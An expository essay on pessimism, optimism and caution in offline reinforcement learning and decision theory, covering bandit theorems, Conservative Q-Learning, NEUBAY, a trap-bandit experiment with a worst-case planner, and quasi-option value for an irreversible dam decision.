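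Underestimating a policy does much less damage than overestimating one. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* proves that a learner's loss is at most the sum of two quantities. The first is small if there is at least one good policy that the learner does not seriously underrate. The second is the learner's largest overestimate of any policy. A few expert demonstrations can keep the first small, but the second stays large unless the learner knows enough about every policy. Most real tasks have many bad policies and few good ones, and the data are informative about only a small share of all policies. A learner that takes its estimates at face value will therefore probably choose a policy it overrates, and that policy will probably be bad.

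Online learners overestimate too, and until they correct an inflated value, the error spreads to their estimates for other states. Many online algorithms that use neural networks therefore combine pessimistic estimates with active exploration. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm from 2018, trains two value estimators and uses the lower estimate when it updates its values. It also adds a bonus for choosing actions more randomly. Like optimism, the bonus keeps the agent from settling too early on familiar actions, but it isn't strictly optimism because it rewards variety rather than uncertainty.

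### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extended the lower-confidence-bound rule to decisions with several steps. They consider episodes of *H* steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state *s* and action *a* at step *h*, it calculates

*Q*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = *r̂*ₕ(*s*, *a*) + *V̂*ₕ₊₁(*s*, *a*) − Γₕ(*s*, *a*).

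Here *r̂* is the estimated reward, *V̂*ₕ₊₁(*s*, *a*) is the estimated average value of the next state, and Γ is a margin for uncertainty. The algorithm limits the result to between 0 and the number of remaining steps, because the total reward can't fall outside that range. In each state, the policy takes the action with the highest *Q*, and that *Q* is the state's value.

The margin has to be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate is wrong by more than its margin. In a small environment where the learner can count how often each action appears in the record, the margin is roughly proportional to one over the square root of that count. The pessimist also avoids a familiar action that leads to an unfamiliar state, because each state's value is used in the calculation for the previous step.

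When the margins hold, the chosen policy's value is below the best policy's by at most

2 · Σₕ E\*[Γₕ(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ)],

where E\* is the average over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. If an episode has 20 steps and the margin is 0.05 everywhere along the best policy's path, the learner loses at most 2 of the 20 available points, whatever is missing elsewhere in the record.

The reason is the same as with the slot machine arms. The subtracted margins keep the learner from overrating the policy it chooses, even if that policy follows an unfamiliar path. A good path with plenty of data has a pessimistic estimate close to its true value. The learner picks another path only if that path's pessimistic estimate is at least as high, and that path's true value is at least as high as its estimate.

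Researchers describe this requirement in terms of coverage. A dataset covers a policy if it contains enough examples of the actions the policy would take, in the states where it would take them. Learners that trust their averages typically need data that cover every policy they might choose. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a decision tree. If the tree has two branches at each of 20 steps, the data would have to cover all 1,048,576 paths. A pessimistic learner needs good data on only one good path. No single episode has to contain that whole path, because the learner can combine steps from different episodes that pass through the same states.

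The same argument works for any policy the data cover, even if it isn't the best possible policy, so a pessimist does nearly as well as the best covered policy and may do better. But if the data cover only poor policies, the guarantee is weak.

A simpler approach is to imitate whoever produced the data. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* compares imitation with pessimism on a record that mixes a few expert episodes with many random actions. An imitator copies the mixture and gets worse as the share of random actions grows, while a pessimist that measures its uncertainty continues to act much like the expert. Some methods fall between the two and penalise departures from what the recorded agents usually did. These methods may fail to find the best policy even with unlimited data, because they penalise a rare action even when the learner knows its result well.

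### Conservative Q-Learning

Margins are difficult to calculate for a neural network, which has to estimate values for states that never occurred in exactly the same form. Jiang and Xie note that the common shortcuts break the theoretical guarantee. Conservative Q-Learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids explicit margins. While the network learns to predict values, an extra training penalty keeps it from rating other actions far above the recorded one. In the usual version, the penalty for each recorded step is proportional to

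ln Σₐ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, recorded action).

The logarithm is close to the highest value of any action in the state. Suppose there are two actions and the network gives the recorded one a value of 1. The expression is about 4.0 if the network gives the other action a value of 5, and about 0.7 if it gives that action a value of 1. Training therefore lowers high estimates that the data don't support.

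Conservative Q-Learning became a standard point of comparison, but newer methods now outperform it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) lists results for 12 datasets of simulated running and hopping, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. Conservative Q-Learning averages 61.6, and VIPO, a pessimistic method from 2025, averages 83.6.

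### When optimism is just as good on paper

The thousand-arm example favors pessimism, but a small change reverses the result. Suppose the familiar arm has an average reward of 0.1 and each of the thousand others has an average of 0.9. The familiar arm's lower bound is about 0.03, and the others' lower bounds are all below −1. The pessimistic rule therefore picks the familiar arm and loses 0.8 per pull, whereas the greedy rule lost only 0.3 in the original example. About 900 of the thousand single pulls gave a reward, which is strong evidence for trying another arm. The pessimistic rule doesn't use this evidence because it scores each arm only on that arm's own data.

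Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proved that this symmetry is general. They studied rules that pick the arm with the highest value of

average reward + α / √*n*.

A positive α makes the rule optimistic, a negative α makes it pessimistic, and α = 0 gives the greedy rule. For any α within a suitable range around zero, the expected loss per pull in the worst case is at most

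12 · √(ln(*k*/δ) / *n*ₘᵢₙ),

where *n*ₘᵢₙ is the number of pulls of the least-tried arm and the theorem sets δ according to *k* and *n*ₘᵢₙ. Since no rule can guarantee a loss below a constant divided by √*n*ₘᵢₙ, all these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. That is, their worst-case losses are nearly as small as any rule can achieve.

The tie arises because the worst case depends on the arm with the least data. A pessimist may reject that arm even if it is the best, and an optimist may choose it even if it is bad. In the thousand-arm example, the least-tried arm was pulled only once and the bound is far above 1, so the bound is uninformative for all three rules.

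An example with two arms shows the trade-off. Suppose the dataset has 400 pulls of arm A and 25 of arm B, each arm's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and one arm's average reward is 0.4 higher. With α set to −1, 0 or 1, the rules pick the worse arm with the following probabilities.

| Rule | A is better | B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.4% | 11% |
| Greedy | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Optimistic | 11% | 0.4% |

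A learner can do better in one column only by doing worse in the other. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any offline rule, there are problems where its loss is many times that of a more suitable rule, and that this ratio has no upper limit as the data grow. In online bandits, by contrast, some algorithms are close to the best achievable rate on every problem in the long run.

### The criterion that favours pessimism

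To distinguish between the rules, Xiao and colleagues introduced a finer criterion called weighted minimax. It divides a rule's loss on each problem by a measure of how hard it is to estimate the best arm's average, even for someone who knows which arm that is. A large loss therefore counts for less if the record contains little information about the best arm. Under this criterion, the pessimistic rule is within a logarithmic factor of optimal, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

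This criterion gives little weight to the cases where pessimism fails, such as the reversed version of the thousand-arm example. The criterion therefore seems reasonable when competent people produced the data, since they probably used good actions often, but it gives little reason for pessimism if they may have overlooked the best action. Jin and colleagues also prove that pessimism is close to minimax optimal in environments with a certain linear structure. According to Xiao and colleagues, this result does not contradict the tie, because it also weights problems by how much uncertainty the data leave about the best policy.

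Xiao and colleagues offer a second argument, based on how often each rule has the advantage. A pessimist needs plenty of data on one good arm, while an optimist needs plenty of data on every arm worse than some good one, so that none of them looks good merely because it is poorly known. Suppose five of ten arms, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one pull each. The pessimist then has the smaller upper bound on its loss in at least 99.6% of cases. With two arms, this figure falls to one half. In simulations, the pessimist's actual loss was also smaller more often as the number of arms grew. However, real records rarely cover a random set of arms, so these percentages don't apply directly to them.

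Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, conclude from the tie that pessimism may not play a special role in offline learning. But they also found a use for it in a related problem, where a learner chooses an action in every round but sees only the reward of an action that someone else chose. Their algorithm shrinks its reward estimates slightly towards zero. After *n* rounds with *K* actions, its expected loss compared with a fixed policy π is at most

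√(2 · *C* · *n* · ln *K*),

provided that it uses a learning rate suited to *C*. Here *C* measures how poorly the observations cover π. If π always takes the same action, *C* is 1 divided by the probability that the other person takes it, so it is 2 for an action they take half the time and 1,000 for one they take once in a thousand rounds. A standard algorithm without the shrinkage has a bound that depends on the rarest action, even when the learner is competing with a policy that the observations cover well.

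### How many further trials change the answer

A company that deploys a new policy can often keep learning from its results. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies this intermediate case, in which the learner starts with a record of past pulls and then gets *T* more. If *T* is 1, this is the offline problem, and optimism and pessimism do equally well in the worst case. As *T* increases, the worst-case loss of the pessimist grows in proportion to *T*, because the pessimist may never try the best arm. The optimist's grows only with the square root of *T* once the new pulls greatly outnumber the old ones.

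They also compared each rule with the logging policy, which keeps choosing arms in the same proportions as the record. A company usually wants a new policy to do at least as well as the old one. By this measure, pessimism has the better guarantee when few pulls remain and the record covers some arms much better than others. If the record covers all arms equally, optimism is at least as good for any number of further pulls.

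One simulation had 20 arms and 2,000 recorded pulls, 200 for each of the first ten arms and none for the rest. The first ten arms gave an average reward of 0.5. In one version, all the unrecorded arms gave 0.25, and pessimism did better than optimism over both 200 and 2,000 further pulls. In the other version, one unrecorded arm gave 0.75. A pessimist never tries that arm, so it loses 0.25 per pull relative to always pulling the best arm, or 50 points over 200 pulls and 500 over 2,000. Even so, the pessimist beat the optimist over 200 pulls, because the optimist was still testing the bad arms. Over 2,000 pulls, the optimist won clearly.

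Whether optimism or pessimism works better depends on the number of pulls left, so Sentenac and colleagues designed an algorithm called OTO that switches between them. At each step, it calculates an exploration budget. The budget rises when exploratory pulls have reliably earned more than a safe benchmark and falls when they have earned less. It also includes a small amount for every pessimistic pull already made or still possible. The algorithm takes the optimistic choice if the budget is positive and the pessimistic one otherwise. The budget starts larger when more pulls remain, so the algorithm can explore early and make up for the loss later. If the number of remaining pulls is unknown, the algorithm starts with a small estimate and doubles it whenever that limit is reached. In the simulations, its results were between those of the two simple rules or close to the better one.

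The budget works because an exploratory pull loses at most about one point and the safe arm stays available. If a pull could lead into a trap, the agent might never get the later safe pulls that are supposed to make up for the loss.

A second experiment used millions of records of mobile advertisements. Sentenac and colleagues trained a model to predict clicks and let it choose among ten advertisements 30,000 times. They then trained six new models on the outcomes of those choices. On a held-out part of these outcomes, the old model had a prediction error of 0.666 and the best-looking new one had 0.566. On a random sample of advertisements, the old model's error was 0.394 and the new one's was 0.640. The first test was misleading because it contained only advertisements that the old model had selected. Deploying the best-looking model without further learning gave worse results than all the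 other methods in every test.

The learner had to choose among the models while they were in use. When the candidates included a model better than the old one, pessimism did better over 3,000 further choices, and optimism did better over 300,000. When the old model was the best, pessimism stayed ahead over both periods, though the gap narrowed. With moderate settings, OTO came close to the better of the two approaches in each case.

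### An arm that is missing from the data

NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), which Ni and colleagues introduced in 2026, is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. It builds many models that fit the data and looks for the policy that does best on average across them. The policy has a memory, so it can change its behaviour during use, without further training, as new observations show which models were wrong.

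Ni and colleagues first illustrate the idea with two slot machine arms. All the recorded pulls are of one arm, which pays 0.5 on average. The models' predictions are close together for this arm but differ about ten times as much for the missing one. The finished policy gets 100 pulls. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, it always pulls the recorded arm. Without a penalty, it briefly tries the missing arm and then keeps whichever seems better. The policy without a penalty does slightly worse than the pessimistic one if the missing arm pays less than 0.5, and much better if that arm pays a good deal more.

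As in the reversible 100-step example, the Bayesian does better only because it can use what it learns. If the policy had a single pull, its choice would depend only on the prior for the missing arm.

In larger environments, the learner practises in its models before deployment. It imagines a run of *H* steps and estimates the value of an action as

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γ^(*H*−1)*r*_*H* + γ^*H* · *Q*,

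where the *r* terms are imagined rewards, γ is the discount factor and *Q* is the learner's own estimate of everything that follows. Overestimation enters mainly through *Q*. With γ = 0.99, *Q* has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but only about 8% after 256. Longer imagined runs therefore reduce overestimation without a pessimistic penalty, although errors in the models can build up along the way. NEUBAY uses 100 models, and stops a run when they disagree more than they do anywhere in the data.

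NEUBAY needed these long runs. On the 12 running and hopping datasets, a stricter limit on disagreement made the runs much shorter and lowered the average score from 80.1 to 22.5, because the short-run versions severely overestimated their values. NEUBAY also avoids relying on its models where they are uncertain, but without assuming that unfamiliar actions are bad.

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from four groups of simulated tasks. It achieved the best average score so far on 7 of them, and 3 of these improvements were statistically significant. The leading pessimistic methods still had higher averages in all four groups. (For the hand and maze tasks, the comparison is with the best method that learns a model of the environment.)

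| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Leading pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping, D4RL | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Running and hopping, NeoRL | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand, Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Maze navigation, AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY's results depend strongly on the type of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies, 5 of 7 from medium-quality policies with moderately broad coverage, and only 3 of 15 from medium-quality policies with narrow coverage. Pessimism therefore still has the advantage when the data come from fairly competent behaviour and include few alternatives. This fits the theory, since a learner then has a decent policy to stay close to and many untried actions it could overrate.

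Adding a penalty to NEUBAY had mixed effects. On one hopping dataset with narrow coverage, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On the four maze datasets where NEUBAY had any success, every penalty lowered the average from 43.2 to 12 or less, even though the best methods for those tasks are pessimistic in other ways. Over the 12 running and hopping datasets, a small penalty barely changed the average, but the largest penalty reduced it to 57.4. The form and strength of a method's pessimism can matter as much as whether the method is pessimistic at all.

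All these scores rely on settings chosen by testing finished policies in the true environment. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings this way for each dataset. This is common practice, and they note that the methods they compare against do the same. But a hospital that turns to offline learning because it cannot experiment on patients could not choose its settings this way.

Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY where the policy can adapt during use, and suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical. In their slot machine example, a bad first pull of the missing arm loses at most one point. But in a hospital's records, a dose may be missing because doctors knew it was lethal. A learner that treats the dose as merely untested will overlook this evidence, and even a brief test could kill the patient.

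## A two-armed bandit with a trap: what worst-case planning costs

A hospital may have no sound way to estimate how likely a dose missing from its records is to be lethal, but a Bayesian agent needs that probability before it can choose. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind people can't measure. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) calls the second kind Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, and defines it as not knowing the probabilities of the outcomes.

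Many people treat the two kinds differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies that it is less likely.

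The maximin rule fits both. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on blue may have no chance of winning. "Not red" wins with probability 2/3, while "not blue" may win with probability only 1/3. That fit doesn't prove that people use maximin. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people have learned to suspect that whoever offers them a bet can manipulate the odds.

### Between the best and the worst case

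In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism for agents without probabilities. In the form given by *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013), the agent picks the option with the highest value of

*w* · worst case + (1 − *w*) · best case,

where *w* is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives maximin, and a weight of 0 gives pure optimism.

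According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), Strat interpreted *w* as the agent's own probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly. This interpretation works if the same world is the worst one for every option. In the symmetric trap, where one untried action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0, a weight of 4% gives both actions a score of 0.96 per step. No probabilities could give both actions that score, because exactly one of them is good, so their expected rewards per step must add up to 1.

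The rule also ignores everything between the two extremes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) shows how this follows from Hurwicz's assumptions about ignorance. Suppose there are three possible worlds, and one option yields (0, 0, 10) while another yields (10, 10, 0). Each option yields the same in the first two worlds, so a completely ignorant agent may merge them, which leaves (0, 10) and (10, 0). These differ only in how we label the worlds, so the agent should be indifferent between them. Relabelling the original worlds also makes (10, 10, 0) as good as (0, 10, 10), so (0, 0, 10) must be as good as (0, 10, 10).

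The agent must therefore be indifferent between (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10), although the second is better in one world and equal in the others. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) reports that Gustafsson uses this conflict to argue against the merging step.

### Worst-case planning over several steps

A robust MDP applies maximin to a sequence of decisions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as a game. The planner chooses a policy, and then an imaginary opponent called Nature chooses the most harmful transition probabilities from an uncertainty set, which contains all those plausible given the data.

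Nature's choice stays fixed, so even a worst-case planner can benefit from learning it. One of Grand-Clément's examples resembles the symmetric trap, except that each action yields its reward of 1 or 0 only once before the agent returns to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that already knows the good action gets a value of 4.74. An agent that tosses a coin on every visit can guarantee only 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin on the first visit, sees where it ends up and then always takes the good action can guarantee 4.29. A maximin planner therefore chooses to learn here, because it has to try something and no known action is safer.

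With a general uncertainty set, even finding the worst case for a single policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Planners therefore often assume "rectangularity", which means that the probabilities for each state can vary independently of those for other states. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) warns that this can be very conservative when the same factors affect many states. For example, if one road is slow in rain and another is slow in sunshine, a planner that assumes rectangularity has to expect both to be slow on the same day.

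### The trap-bandit experiment

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that combines ordinary probabilities with Knightian uncertainty. It is mainly meant for worlds that none of the agent's hypotheses fully describes, such as a world containing other agents that predict its behaviour. In a small bandit problem, the agent keeps a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the action whose lowest expected reward under any of them is highest (maximin). If the set contains only one hypothesis, the agent acts like an ordinary Bayesian.

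In 2026, researchers built the first working agent of this kind and tested it on slot machine arms. In an early test, the probability of a payout could change before every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. It would have done so even after a long winning streak on the first arm, because that arm's probability could still drop to 0.3 on the next pull.

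In the main experiment, the world stayed the same throughout each run, so the agent could learn about it. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. The world was either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm was trapped and occasionally gave −1000.

Every agent started with even odds on which arm paid more. The Bayesian agents also assigned a probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probability and planned for the worse of the two possibilities. Greedy agents took the action with the highest current expected value, and the others used Thompson sampling.

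| Risky worlds | Agent | Assumed chance of risk | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case planner | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson sampler | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampler | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Worst-case planner | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
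| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampler | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

These regrets imply that each run lasted 100 pulls and that each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of giving −1000. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4 on average, and the highest regret, 40, is 100 times that. In a risky world, the trapped arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull and the other arm 0.3, so each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, and the highest regret, 960, is again 100 times that. The regrets count expected losses, so a pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 even if it doesn't give −1000.

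### When the better-paying arm is worth pulling

Suppose a greedy Bayesian has worked out which arm pays more and thinks the world is risky with probability *p*. Compared with the other arm, the better-paying one gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. On average, it gains

0.4(1 − *p*) − 9.6*p* = 0.4 − 10*p*,

which is positive only when *p* is below 4%.

The Hurwicz rule gives the same threshold if we apply it to the expected rewards in the two worlds. The better-paying arm has a best case of 0.7 and a worst case of −9.3, so its score is 0.7 − 10*w*, where *w* is the weight on the worst case. The other arm scores 0.3 whatever the weight, so the agent avoids the better-paying arm when *w* is above 4%. The weight acts as a probability because the risky world is the worst case for the only arm whose expected reward differs between the two worlds.

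A Bayesian agent that assumes a 1% chance of risk is below the threshold. Once it has identified the higher-reward arm, it keeps pulling it until it gets a reward of −1000. That result is impossible in a safe world, so the agent switches. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 trapped pulls is 63%, close to the reported 65%.

The worst-case planner effectively puts all the weight on the risky world, but any weight above 4% would lead to the same choice. The Bayesian did badly because it estimated the risk at 1% when it was 99%. A Bayesian that started at even odds would have acted like the planner.

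In mostly safe worlds, the median loss is 0.4 points for the Bayesian and 39.6 for the planner. These medians leave out the rare catastrophes, so they make the Bayesian look slightly better than it is. Including the 1% of worlds that are risky, the Bayesian should lose about 7 points per run on average, and the planner about 39. The planner's caution still loses it many more points, but the gap is smaller than the one between the medians.

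The 4% threshold applies to an agent that looks only one pull ahead. An agent that plans for all 100 pulls can accept a little more risk, because its plan includes stopping after the first −1000. If it pulls the better-paying arm until then, it gains 40 points in a safe world and loses about 609 on average in a risky one, so its threshold is about 6%.

### Why the cautious agents also pull the trapped arm

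At first, no agent knows which arm is trapped, and there is no third action, such as waiting or asking. In a risky world, each arm is equally likely to be worth −9.3 or 0.3, which averages −4.5. The worst-case planner therefore has to choose at random and picks the trapped arm half the time. A Bayesian that correctly assumes a 99% chance of risk faces the same tie.

The planner then switches arms if its first pull yields a reward of 1 and stays with the same arm if it yields nothing. A reward raises the probability that it has found the higher-reward arm to 70%. In a risky world, that is also the probability that the arm is trapped, so the arm's expected value falls to about −6.4, compared with −2.6 for the other arm.

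A few misleading results can send the planner back to the trapped arm. If we follow these rules through a run and ignore small differences in how ties arise, the median number of trapped pulls is one and the average is about three. This matches the reported median of 9.6 and implies a catastrophe in about 3% of runs, compared with the reported 4%. The Bayesian with the right prior makes the same choices and gets identical results.

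After that, the planner mostly stays with the arm that gives a reward 30% of the time. This arm behaves the same way in both kinds of world, so the planner never learns from pulling it whether the world is safe. In a safe world, the planner typically pulls the worse arm 99 times and loses 39.6 points.

### When evidence can make the planner less cautious

Pulling the better-paying arm provides some evidence about its risk, but an agent may be unable to use that evidence. Suppose the agent considers every probability of risk from 0 to 1 and updates each by Bayes' rule. After any number of pulls without a catastrophe, the range is still 0 to 1, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls belief inertia. No finite series of good results rules out a risky world, although a single −1000 would rule out a safe one.

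If the range starts at 1% to 99% instead, it can narrow. After about 770 pulls of the better-paying arm without a catastrophe, even the highest probability falls below 4%. But the worst-case planner won't make those pulls, because it acts on the highest probability, and 99% is too high for it to risk the first one.

Some algorithms avoid this by combining optimism and pessimism. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies bandit problems in which each hypothesis gives a set of possible outcome distributions for every arm, and an adversary may choose any distribution from the true hypothesis's set at each pull. The agent's regret measures how far it falls short of the best average reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for one class of these problems, with regret that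 grows roughly as the square root of time. The algorithm is pessimistic about what the adversary will do under a hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true.

The same approach could lead to either choice in the trap bandit, depending on which hypotheses the designer gives the agent. If "safe" and "risky" are separate hypotheses, optimism favours the better-paying arm until it first yields −1000. If a single hypothesis allows both possibilities, the agent should stay with the other arm. It has no regret even if the world is safe, because the hypothesis guarantees only 0.3 per pull.

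Maximin's choice also depends on which worlds the designer includes. Suppose we add a third world in which only the worse-paying arm is trapped. That arm's worst case is then 0.3 − 10 = −9.7, slightly lower than the better-paying arm's −9.3. A maximin agent that knows which arm pays more now prefers the better-paying one and keeps pulling it until the first −1000. In the original risky world, this agent does about as badly as the Bayesian that underestimated the risk. Maximin ignores probabilities, so adding the third world has this effect however unlikely that world is.

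### A large loss in a short run

The "trap" in this experiment is a large loss that doesn't reduce what the agent can earn afterwards, so the loss is easier to make up in a longer run. An agent that pulls the better-paying arm until the first −1000 loses at most 960 points on average in a risky world, however long the run. Over 10,000 pulls, it gains 4,000 points in a safe world, so testing the arm is worthwhile unless the chance that the world is risky is above about 81%.

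An agent using maximin still avoids the test, because in the risky world it would always do better without it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) recommends minimax regret as a less conservative rule, which minimises the greatest possible regret. Over 10,000 pulls, an agent that avoids the better-paying arm can have a regret of up to 4,000 points, while one that tests it has a regret of at most about 960, so an agent using minimax regret would test the arm. Over 100 pulls, the figures are 40 and 609, so it would avoid the arm.

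If the catastrophe instead left the agent with no reward for the rest of the run, the possible loss would grow with the length of the run, as the possible gain does. The threshold for always pulling the better-paying arm rather than always pulling the other would level off at about 57% in very long runs, instead of rising towards 100%. The experiment doesn't test this case. It also gives the agents the exact payout probabilities and only two kinds of world, so it doesn't show how an agent should plan when it doesn't know what form a catastrophe might take.

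## A valley that can be dammed only once: caution without pessimism

The worst-case planner in the trap bandit held back because it assumed the worst, but two economics papers from 1974 give a reason for holding back that applies even to a planner who cares only about the average outcome. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows that when an activity's environmental costs are uncertain, the uncertainty itself lowers the net benefit of going ahead in some important cases. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and proves that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Economists now use Henry's term "irreversibility effect" for the general idea that a planner who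 expects to learn more should lean towards the choice that keeps more options open.

Arrow and Fisher gave the name quasi-option value to what a planner gains by keeping a choice open until information arrives. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of waiting for a planner who expects to know more at the next decision, minus the value of waiting for a planner who expects to know only what they know now.

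### Two periods in the valley

Suppose a government can dam a valley now, or leave it alone and decide again in a second period. The dam is permanent and yields a benefit of 10 per period. The preserved valley yields 8 in the first period. In the second, it yields 30 with probability 0.3, perhaps because one of its plants turns out to contain a valuable drug, and nothing otherwise.

A government that plans on averages values the preserved valley at 9 in the second period, which is less than the dam's 10. If it waits, it therefore expects to build later, for a total of 8 + 10 = 18. Building at once is worth 20, so the government builds right away.

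Now suppose that a botanical survey will reveal the truth before the second period, whether or not the government builds. A government that has waited can keep the valley if it is worth 30 and dam it if it is worth nothing. Waiting is then worth

8 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 24.

The quasi-option value is 24 − 18 = 6, and the government should wait.

Reaching this conclusion requires no pessimism. A government that followed maximin would build the dam, because the dam guarantees 20 and waiting guarantees only 18. An optimist would wait, hoping for 38. Pessimism and optimism lead to the opposite of their usual choices here because the value of the valley is uncertain, not the value of the irreversible action.

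If *p* is the probability that the valley is worth 30, waiting for the survey is worth 18 + 20*p*, which beats building when *p* is above 10%. Without the survey, leaving the valley alone makes sense only if it is preserved in both periods. That is worth 8 + 30*p* on average, which beats building only when *p* is above 40%.

The advantage of waiting also depends on the dam being permanent. If the government could remove it for free, it could build now, collect 10, and still use the survey's result.

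| | Nothing learned | Truth known before period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a permanent dam now | 20 | 20 |
| Build a removable dam now | 20 | 26 |
| Leave the valley alone for now | 18 | 24 |

The survey adds 6 to the value of every plan that leaves a choice open, and nothing to the value of the permanent dam. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis lists the chance to learn as a third requirement for quasi-option value, besides uncertainty and irreversibility. That chance has to be reasonable. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the probability that the survey finishes in time is above one third.

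### Using the number correctly

Quasi-option value can correct a calculation that ignores future information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax on development. A government that plans on averages values not building at 18 and building at 20, so it builds. If it subtracts a tax of 6 from building, the value of building falls to 14 and the government waits, as it should.

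An irreversible project can still be worth building despite the tax. If the dam paid 15 in the first period instead of 10, building at once would be worth 25 and waiting still only 24. The quasi-option value would still be 6, although the net gain from waiting would be −1. Fisher and Hanemann think that Freeman, an economist who had disputed Arrow and Fisher's result, confused quasi-option value with the net gain from waiting. But they agree with him that quasi-option value is a result of a proper analysis, not a separate benefit to include as an input. The figure of 24 already includes it, so adding another 6 for "keeping options open" would count the same gain twice.

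Traeger points out another easy mistake, which is to build now whenever the dam's net present value exceeds the quasi-option value. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares building now, worth 20, with never building, worth 17, so the dam's net present value is 3. But a government that waits can still build later, and that option is worth 1 even if the government learns nothing (18 instead of 17). It should build now only if the net present value exceeds the sum of this 1 and the quasi-option value of 6, which is 7. If the dam paid 13.5 in the first period, its net present value would be 6.5, which is more than the quasi-option value, but waiting would still be better by 0.5.

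The finance literature has its own "option value", due to Dixit and Pindyck. In the valley, this is the best the government can do when it may wait and learn (24) minus the best it can do when it must choose now or never (20), which is 4. Both measures lead to the same decision if the planner uses them correctly.

### How far the effect reaches

The result is clearest when the choice is all or nothing, or when benefits rise in proportion to the amount preserved. Attanasi and Montesano (2011), in *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions*, note that with other benefit functions, the prospect of information can either increase or reduce preservation. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

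The best choice also depends on which options are irreversible. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that irreversibility can lower the best initial investment, raise it, or have either effect, depending on which later changes are blocked. Suppose the permit to build in the valley expires after the first period. Leaving the valley alone is then as final as damming it, and the survey comes too late to affect the decision. Preservation is worth 17, so the government should build.

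People seem to follow the basic logic, at least in the laboratory. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) varied how much information subjects could expect before a later choice. They found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information take a less irreversible position.

### When only building reveals the truth

The survey provides passive information, which arrives whatever the government does with the valley. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In dependent learning, the information is active, meaning that only development produces it.

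Suppose there is no survey, and the government can find out what the valley was worth only by damming it. The government then learns nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth 18 again and the quasi-option value is zero. If it builds, it learns the valley's worth too late to use the information. Building is still worth 20, so the government should build. Waiting had no option value in the final version of the 100-step example either, for the same reason.

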